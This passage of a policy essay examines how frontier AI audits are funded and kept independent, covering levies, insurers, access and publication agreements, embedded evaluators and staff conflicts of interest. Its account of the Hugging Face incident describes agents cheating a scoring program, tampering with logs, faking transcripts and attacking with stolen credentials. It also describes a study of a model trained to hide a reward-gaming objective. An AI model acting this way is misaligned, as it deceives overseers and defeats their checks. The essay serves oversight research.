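| Computing, at $0.4m per audit | $4m |
| Administration and reserve | $6m |
| **Total** | **$60m** |

A levy of about 0.04% would pay for the audits if each of the eight companies had $19 billion of capital spending, the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range. Their proposed rate of 0.05% would raise $76 million. Even if audits cost twice as much, the rate needed would stay below 0.1%.

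Dividing the bill equally would be harder on small developers. Each would owe $7.5 million, which is 1.5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois Act but only 0.015% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A levy proportional to size avoids this. The largest company would again pay the biggest share, but it could not influence the auditors by threatening to leave.

A proposed California ballot measure, reviewed by the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), would create a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies and fund it by charging them up to 0.5% of their revenue in the state. At the full rate, the companies would need $12 billion in combined California revenue to produce the $60 million in the example. The commission could use that money to pay for audits, but it would also have to fund the rest of its regulatory work.

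CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom's experts recommended a surcharge in November 2026, which the state would add to the fees AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud meant to widen access to AI computing. It would not fund audits, and developers would still pay their auditors directly unless the state changed that too.

The surcharge could discourage thorough audits. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a developer would pay an extra $500,000 on a $5 million audit but only $100,000 on a $1 million one. A developer free to choose the cheaper audit would save on both the fee and the surcharge. The state could avoid this problem by setting the fee itself or by basing the surcharge on the developer's size. A state that assigned auditors, as the experts also suggested, could set the fees at the same time.

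A legislature also has to decide where the levy goes. California's registry law puts the money collected from auditors into a fund, which the agency can spend only on running the registry and only after the legislature approves, according to CalMatters. If a levy for audits went into a similar fund, developers that had to pay it could still lobby legislators not to release the money. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, receives its levy directly, although its budget still needs federal approval.

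### If developers control the fund's board

A pooled fund protects auditors only if developers do not control its board. If developers appointed four of its seven members, they could favour lenient auditors without rejecting a single report. They could define the required experience so that a critical organisation did not qualify, leave an awkward test off the list of approved methods, or set the fee too low for careful work. A levy would not prevent this, because a law can compel companies to pay and still let them decide how the board spends the money.

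The board of a fund that pays for several developers' audits could put more pressure on an auditor than any single client. Suppose one developer's future fees are worth $8 million to an auditor, and an honest report would reduce the chance of keeping them by 30 percentage points. The expected cost to the auditor would be $2.4 million. If the auditor's work for five such developers all came through one fund, $40 million would depend on the fund's board. The same fall in the auditor's chances would then have an expected cost of $12 million, and it would have no other developer to turn to for work.

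Developers on a fund's board are competitors, and some might welcome a damaging report on a rival. They would have a stronger common interest in avoiding findings that affected all of them, such as evidence that nobody could reliably monitor AI agents or that the whole industry needed stricter rules. A fund they controlled could therefore pay for frank reports about individual companies and still neglect the most important questions.

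Koivula and Tlaie recommend an independent administrator and cite the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran. This independence lasts only as long as the administrator's contract. Developers that provide a fund's first money may also write its founding rules, including those for replacing its managers. The founding rules should therefore give people without industry ties a majority on the board and fixed terms that contributors cannot cut short. A lottery could assign the auditors, and the board could publish its reasons whenever it excluded an auditor or rejected a method.

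Even a well-designed board would control only the money, and the developer could still withhold access.

### Public budgets

Government money frees an auditor from depending on the industry and can pay for work that no company would choose to buy. Governments can employ evaluators themselves, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute (AISI), or pay outside organisations. METR receives money from AISI, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice on the risk of losing control of AI systems. The EU contract provides only a small part of METR's income, so the AI Office could put little pressure on METR by threatening to cancel it.

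Anthropic's framework suggests that a government agency could eventually add to the work of independent evaluators or even replace them. That would end the reliance on developers' fees, but it would leave a single payer whose priorities can change at an election. To help its auditors survive such a change, a government could commit money for several years and let them accept funds from elsewhere. Outside funding might matter more, since a new legislature can usually undo an old one's budget but cannot cancel a foreign government's contract or a foundation's grant.

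Funding audits from public budgets may also be unfair, because taxpayers would pay to check products whose profits go to private companies. A levy makes the developers pay instead, and the government can still top it up when audits become more expensive.

### Insurers

Insurance would give the insurer a financial reason to want an accurate audit, whereas most of these arrangements try to remove the auditor's financial interest in the result. An essay published by AI Frontiers and also carried by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes that the state require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay claims with its own capital, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer carefully. The developer would still pay for the audit through its premium, but the insurer would choose the auditor.

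Safety inspection has grown out of insurance before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the beginning of TÜV, now a group of inspection companies. Boiler owners had good reason to support inspections because an explosion could destroy their own property. Boilers also tended to fail one at a time. An AI disaster, by contrast, could mostly harm people with no connection to the developer, and a single flaw could cause losses in many countries at once.

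Insurers will take harm to third parties into account only if the law makes developers liable for it. Koivula and Tlaie therefore consider strong liability rules necessary. They also note that lower premiums are hard to rely on as an incentive because AI risks are systemic and global.

An insurer has more reason to pay for an audit when it provides more cover. Suppose that careful verification reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, and that the audit costs $5 million a year. An insurer that has to pay at most $100 million saves an expected $1 million a year, which is less than the audit costs, while one that has to pay up to $1 billion saves $10 million. The insurer breaks even at $500 million of cover. A legislature could therefore give insurers a reason to pay for audits by requiring more cover than that, even if no insurer could bear the whole loss.

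Insurers might not demand every worthwhile precaution. Suppose a safeguard would reduce expected losses by $1 billion a year but cost the developer $50 million a year. If the developer had $1 billion of cover, leaving the safeguard out would add only about $10 million to its premium. The developer would pay the extra premium, and the public would bear most of the additional expected loss. Requiring more cover would help, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to offer. Beyond that, the government would have to stop the developer from operating, lower the requirement or take on part of the risk itself.

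Competition between insurers could also weaken inspections. Suppose that three insurers honestly estimate the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Ignoring overheads and profit, they would charge $5 million, $10 million and $20 million. The developer would choose the cheapest policy, so the most optimistic insurer would win the business even if its estimate was wrong. An insurer that demanded a long audit before a release would be at a further disadvantage. This resembles shopping for credit ratings, except that an insurer that underestimates the risk eventually has to pay the claims, provided it is still solvent.

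Insurers would be slow to learn from experience that they had mispriced the risk. Eight developers produce only 80 years of combined experience in a decade. If each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, independently of the others, there would be a 45% chance of no disasters in that decade. If the yearly risk were 2%, there would still be a 20% chance of none. An insurer could therefore charge half the right premium for ten years without finding out. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could provide more data, but developers would need to report them fully to insurers, and nobody yet knows how well small incidents predict large ones.

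An insurer wants a frank report so that it can set the right premium, but it would often prefer to keep that report private. People who sue the developer could use a published list of faults, and the insurer might have to pay the damages. A law that relied on insurers to commission audits would have to require the full report to go to the state as well, and set minimum standards for the audit so that insurers could not compete by requiring less thorough ones.

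## Access to models and the right to publish

METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it needs their permission to examine most of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its reports on the abilities of AI models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR partnered with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download.

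The developer decides what an evaluator sees, when and for how long, and whether it may publish what it finds. For an evaluator funded by donations, V in the softening condition consists almost entirely of this access. Access also shapes reports that nobody has softened, because an honest evaluator can describe only what it has seen. The letter that AI researchers signed in September 2026 sets conditions on ownership, payment and other business, but an evaluator could meet those conditions and still depend on a developer for access and permission to publish.

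### What an evaluation agreement controls

Developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Each clause can affect the evaluator's independence.

The scope clause sets which questions the evaluator may answer. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous by retraining it. OpenAI was about to release the model for anyone to download. METR made 17 recommendations, but disclosed that OpenAI had set guidelines on which kinds of recommendation were in scope (METR 2025). A narrow scope allows a small team to finish useful work before a release, but it misleads readers if they take a review of one set of experiments for a review of the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when new problems emerge.

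The methods evaluators can use depend on how much access they have to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole system, including its internal calculations, and retrain it. Evaluators also benefit from a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

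Time limits vary widely. METR says it had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before the model's release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss in a short test. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, then 1,000 test conversations have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and 30,000 have about a 95% chance. A developer that limits how many questions an evaluator can send per hour therefore limits what the evaluator can find. But longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

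Confidentiality clauses protect legitimate secrets, but they can also hide the conditions an evaluator worked under. Epoch AI's contract, for example, stopped it from revealing that OpenAI had helped pay for its mathematics test. OpenAI was more open about the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 it announced that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, would publish the terms of their engagement with their findings (OpenAI, 2026).

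An evaluator can let a developer point out mistakes before publication and still decide what to print, but if publication requires the developer's approval, the developer can block the report. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post, which disclosed this at the top (METR, 2026). OpenAI's reason was that it had shared sensitive information. But a communications department also looks after the company's image, so it is a poor judge of which information is too sensitive to print.

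A developer's power to block reports does most harm when the evaluator cannot disclose that the developer has used it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models have a serious fault. Evaluators examine 50 models, including 10 of the faulty ones, and find every fault, but developers block all 10 unfavourable reports. The public sees favourable reports for 40 models and none for the other 60. Of those 60, 20 are faulty, so a model without a report has a 33% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% for all models. If evaluators could disclose that a developer had blocked a report, the public would know which 10 models they had found to be faulty.

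A right to redact gives a developer less control than a right to block publication, because the conclusion is still published even if the evidence for it is removed. METR now puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. In the statement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assures readers that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Each company first received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

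Finally, a termination clause determines how safely an evaluator can publish findings the developer dislikes. An evaluator that can lose access at any time has to consider its next project while writing up the current one. Ending access also prevents anyone from repeating the tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to the same version of a model, even after the developer has replaced it, so that others can check the results.

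Evaluators have tried to set a minimum for these contracts. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. These include enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated, so the access required depends on the question. Testing whether a model refuses to explain how to make a poison takes much less access than checking a claim about its training. But Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access, specifies when each method is necessary. A developer and an evaluator can therefore cite the same standard and still disagree about how much access it requires.

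In October 2026 METR proposed terms that deal more directly with publication. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and redactions and limits on access would be disclosed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Private interviews matter because employees may be unwilling to criticise a safety practice in front of a manager.

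### What an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1) as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second (AAL-2) as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, the best existing practice |
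| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How risky the company's practices are as a whole, as well as its systems | Yes |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions; evidence from across the company | Firmer conclusions about all relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

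A correct audit finding can soon be out of date, because a developer can change a model, or the software around it, within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's management, with automated monitoring of the models.

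Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale for the access and information evaluators receive. Its lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, which may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The middle level offers grey-box access and substantial information, for models much more capable than their predecessors. The highest level offers white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. A high level on one scale doesn't guarantee a high level on the other, since an evaluator with complete access to a model could still know nothing about how the company guards it against theft.

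In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of access by giving a model a hidden objective and asking others to find it. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when the grading was faulty. They gave it documents about invented faults, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. They also trained it to keep its objective secret.

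Four teams looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

The exercise supports the case for deeper access, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much access helps. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which of the two a developer should hand over first. Later research also supports deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which testers who could see a model's internal activity got more reliable results than questions alone could provide. They add that better access can prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat tests and learn the context of a strange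 result.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR called for companies to log incidents of AI agents misbehaving and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Investigators would ask what motivated the behaviour and how training had produced those motives. Ideally they would be independent, or independent researchers would at least review their work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI soon gave METR the chance to investigate the attack, though on narrower terms.

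Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the team back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. The resulting report was 91 pages long. OpenAI had asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

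About 1,200 agents had been working on a hacking test called ExploitGym, each in its own supposedly isolated environment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. METR and Redwood found that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

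The investigation's scope excluded several important matters: earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of its investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack (METR). The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done, but not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

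The records were unreliable, because agents had faked 7% of the transcripts that the team examined. The team also had too many records for its three people to read, so it used OpenAI's models to analyse them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no sign that either analyst had lied, but someone who read only the summaries would have misunderstood what happened. With more time or staff, people could have checked more of the original records.

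METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. OpenAI influenced the investigation mostly through its scope. For events outside that one week in July, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a post about the findings, argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. Another thought it limited but much better than having only the company's account. Both have a point, since the investigators produced detailed evidence that embarrassed OpenAI but could not examine whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern at the company.

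### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes its own reports on the risks of its models and lets METR review them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for this pilot review. METR could therefore judge whether the redactions would mislead the public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low.

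METR was more critical of the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR later updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an explanation of the differences (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This suggests that qH in the softening condition, the chance of keeping access after an honest report, was high for METR at Anthropic. But this is only one case, and a less famous evaluator might not have fared as well.

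On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August risk report. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. On 5 November METR published a review of the section on automated research, together with its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. From 12 August to 29 October METR interviewed staff and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic did not stop METR's report, although it was preparing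 to sell shares to the public that month and so had reasons to avoid an awkward one.

However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

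Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI progress. Other researchers would need to see the evidence to narrow METR's estimate, which ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The change might be a passing improvement if the lower figure is right, but at the upper end models could become dangerous before anyone had prepared for them.

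Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious because publishing the details could increase the risk that METR was studying. But a second evaluator could examine the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it reached the same conclusion. This back-check would raise d, the chance that someone detects leniency, without revealing anything to competitors.

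### Protecting secrets without hiding findings

Developers have good reasons to worry about what evaluators might leak or misuse. Even modest access can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and design, for example by analysing the probabilities it assigns to words. A version of a model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

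Thieves also target evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and attackers later probed its infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can challenge a researcher's conclusions before publication.

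Many of the remedies are already common in other industries. A developer can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the files the job requires and log what they open. It can show its most sensitive documents in a guarded room on its premises. Evaluators can also study a model's internals through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably reduce the risks enough to make deeper access worthwhile. The measures take up security staff's time, but a standard contract and a single contact person would save some of it.

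Newer techniques could let evaluators check a developer's model or claims without seeing confidential material. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where an evaluator's tests can run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that it released the same model it had tested. Both techniques must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at a large scale, and enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

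Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read, but auditors would need a way to check the summaries. During METR's work at OpenAI, investigators went back to an original transcript and discovered that an AI summary of it was misleading. An auditor that received only the summary could not have noticed. The developer could let the auditor choose the AI model, write its instructions and inspect a random sample of the originals in a guarded room.

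Developers can also give different readers different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted version and sending the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The draft federal law on independent verification organisations would give verifiers a legal right to unredacted material. Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator that thinks a redaction is excessive can only complain publicly.

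### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that AI companies should bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House pledge on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The two companies that went furthest, Anthropic and OpenAI, had sought a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more flexible as they went on.

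On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to admit METR staff. Its stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture could matter, because METR may be unable to judge for itself whether a design change has made a model harder to monitor.

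Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which CNA describes.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

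METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and may redact only narrowly defined kinds of information. SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

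This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it gives the partner an incentive to be lenient. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the company, and it depends on Anthropic for promotion to a higher tier. Anthropic could remove much of this incentive by publishing the criteria for each tier in advance and basing them on security and competence. An evaluator that met the criteria would move up whatever its report concluded.

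One of the agreements OpenAI signed in November, with Apollo, is limited to four specific claims. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering the company's risks, incidents and practices. A short list of claims makes it easier to tell whether the evaluator has finished, but a broad brief gives the evaluator a better chance of finding a problem that the company did not think to mention.

Evaluators who work inside a company every day can learn things that no document request would uncover. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. An evaluator may hear over lunch about a failed test that an outsider might never learn of, and can then ask for the results. METR's earlier visits also suggest that time inside a company is useful. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat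 Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system in a similar three-week exercise.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of inspectors, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank inspectors also have state authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

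Nobody can yet tell whether embedded evaluators become too loyal to their hosts. METR's critical findings in November do not settle the question, because they came from work that began before the six employees moved in. The arrangement does raise V, because employee-level access is worth far more to an evaluator than an ordinary account for testing a model, so losing it would do more harm. People who work in a host's office for months also tend to befriend their hosts, learn to see problems as they do and hesitate to embarrass them.

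METR could guard against this by moving people in and out of the company and having colleagues who have never worked there review the drafts. Moving them too often would waste what they had learned about Anthropic's systems. If two of the six team members were replaced every four months, each person would stay for a year, and at least four would always know the systems. The outside reviewers would need to see the same confidential evidence, or they could only check whether a report was well argued. Anthropic would therefore have to trust more than six people with that evidence.

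## Conflicts of interest among staff, and protection from retaliation

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still employ people who own the developer's shares, used to work there or hope to work there next. Developers can also influence individuals through fear. An employee who talks openly to an evaluator may lose their job, and a researcher who tests a model without permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

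### Shares

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and people who leave to join an evaluator may still own valuable holdings. If a former employee has $5 million of a developer's shares, a harsh report that reduces the company's value by 2% would cost that person $100,000, even though the evaluator itself would lose nothing. Shares can also make staff too harsh on other developers, since someone with a stake in one developer gains when a rival looks unsafe.

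Developers can use equity to keep former staff quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise the company, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. OpenAI later told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not enforce such promises. While the promises stood, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed one.

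The simplest remedy for staff who own shares in an AI developer is to sell them, as the chair of Britain's AI Security Institute did with his stake in Anthropic. But shareholders in a private company often have to wait for the company to organise a sale. Until then, they could stay out of any work on that developer or its close competitors.

An evaluator's owners may also hope to sell the whole firm to a developer. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of the four organisations that signed evaluation agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than the price. But a rule about shares that staff already own would not address an owner's hope of a second offer.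 An evaluation contract could do so by barring the developer from buying the evaluator for, say, two years after the work ends.

### Jobs before and after an audit

AI companies can pay far more than most evaluators can, so an auditor's employee may well want to work for a company under audit. Suppose the move would bring an extra $1 million a year for the next four years, and a lenient report would raise the chance of an offer from 10% to 15%. Leniency would be worth an expected $200,000 to the employee. A one-year cooling-off period would remove the first year of extra pay and cut the expected gain to $150,000. The gain would fall further if the developer might lose interest in the meantime.

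Credit rating agencies offer some evidence that the hope of a future job affects results. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, the analysts' ratings of their future employers were inflated before they changed jobs, but their ratings of other companies were not. The prospect of the job is therefore a likelier explanation than general generosity.

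More encouragingly, Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate, which gives analysts a reason to do good work. Both findings can be true, because an employer may look for skill in general and still benefit from favours from analysts who hope to join it. A permanent ban on such moves would remove the incentive to rate accurately as well as the incentive to do favours.

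California's legislators considered a cooling-off period for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early draft of the auditor registry law that barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted text, as published by CalMatters, bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as their work on it ends.

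The 12-month rule still applies to people who move from a developer to an auditor. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A second rule forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the developer. If the auditor is a firm, this rule seems to cover the firm's work but not what its staff did in earlier jobs. An engineer who built a developer's safeguards could therefore join an audit firm and help to evaluate them 13 months after leaving the developer.

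AB 1405's general test of objectivity covers relationships as well as financial interests, so it might still stop that engineer. A general test can cover conflicts that nobody foresaw, but its limits are unclear, so cautious auditors can't be sure what it allows and careless ones can argue that it doesn't apply to them. The state agency that runs the registry can add professional standards, so it could bring back the cooling-off period after an audit without a new law.

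Licensed accountants satisfy all these requirements if they follow their profession's standards. The main American rules for auditors of listed companies, many of which date from the reforms after Enron, are more specific than California's.

| Tie | California's AB 1405 | US rules for auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Covered only by the general test | Nobody on the audit team, or in their immediate family, may own any |
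| Company employee joins the auditor | 12-month wait for those responsible for the subject of the audit | May not help to audit any period in which they worked for the company |
| Member of the audit team joins the company | Barred only during the audit | One-year wait before taking a senior financial post |
| Other services | No auditing of the auditor's own work | Specific bans, including on bookkeeping and the design of financial systems |
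| Years with one client | No limit | Lead partner must hand over after five years |

If a member of an audit team moves too soon to a senior financial post at the audited company, the company has to find another auditor. This puts part of the burden on the company, which can usually bear it better than the person who moved.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions for frontier AI, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody. But a reader who learns that an auditor owns shares in the developer still can't tell how much the shares affected the report.

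### Consulting alongside audits

An auditor that also sells advice to a developer has reason to be lenient, both to keep the consulting contract and to avoid criticising its own advice. A ban on reviewing one's own work addresses only the second reason. Under such a ban, a firm could still audit a developer's security while advising it on marketing, unless the general test prevented this.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate helping a developer from assessing its models. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if Goodfire later had to judge whether one of those training runs had produced a safe model, it would be assessing the results of its own debugging.

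Financial auditors may not provide certain listed services to the companies they audit, and regulators could write a similar list for AI evaluators. It might include drafting the developer's safety framework, training its safeguards, building its monitoring systems and writing its risk reports. Apollo Research, which sells a product for monitoring AI coding agents, could then audit a developer's monitoring only if the developer used someone else's product. A short list would still let evaluators earn money from other work, which they need to do to depend less on audit fees.

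### How many people would strict rules exclude?

Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them gained that understanding at a developer. The loss of expertise from excluding them depends on how the rule is written. Suppose 100 people can do the most skilled parts of an audit, and 60 of them have worked for one of five leading developers, 12 at each.

| Rule | People left for each audit |
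|---|---|
| Nobody who has ever worked for a developer | 40 |
| Nobody who has ever worked for the developer under audit | 88 |
| Nobody who left the developer under audit in the past year (say, 3 people) | 97 |

A permanent bar on auditing a former employer would be workable with these numbers. It would be much harder to apply in a narrow speciality where only four people are competent and three of them used to work for the same company. Those three could explain the company's systems to the audit team while someone else made the judgements and signed the report.

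Waiting periods after an audit are more likely to discourage recruits. Few people would join an evaluator if they might have to spend a year without suitable work when they left. The waiting period could apply only to jobs at developers the person had audited, and a public or pooled fund could pay people while they waited. Paying five people $400,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or one-thirtieth of the $60 million levy in the earlier example.

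None of these rules changes the outlook that former employees share with a developer, and they may bring that outlook to audits of its competitors too. An audit team could balance this by including senior people who made their careers in other fields, such as aviation safety or computer security.

### Testing without permission

Outsiders can test a public model without a testing contract, but they take a risk. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a tester has to ask it to, which looks like misuse to the developer. Terms of service commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards. The developer can close the tester's account, which may end the project, or sue for breach of contract or under anti-hacking law.

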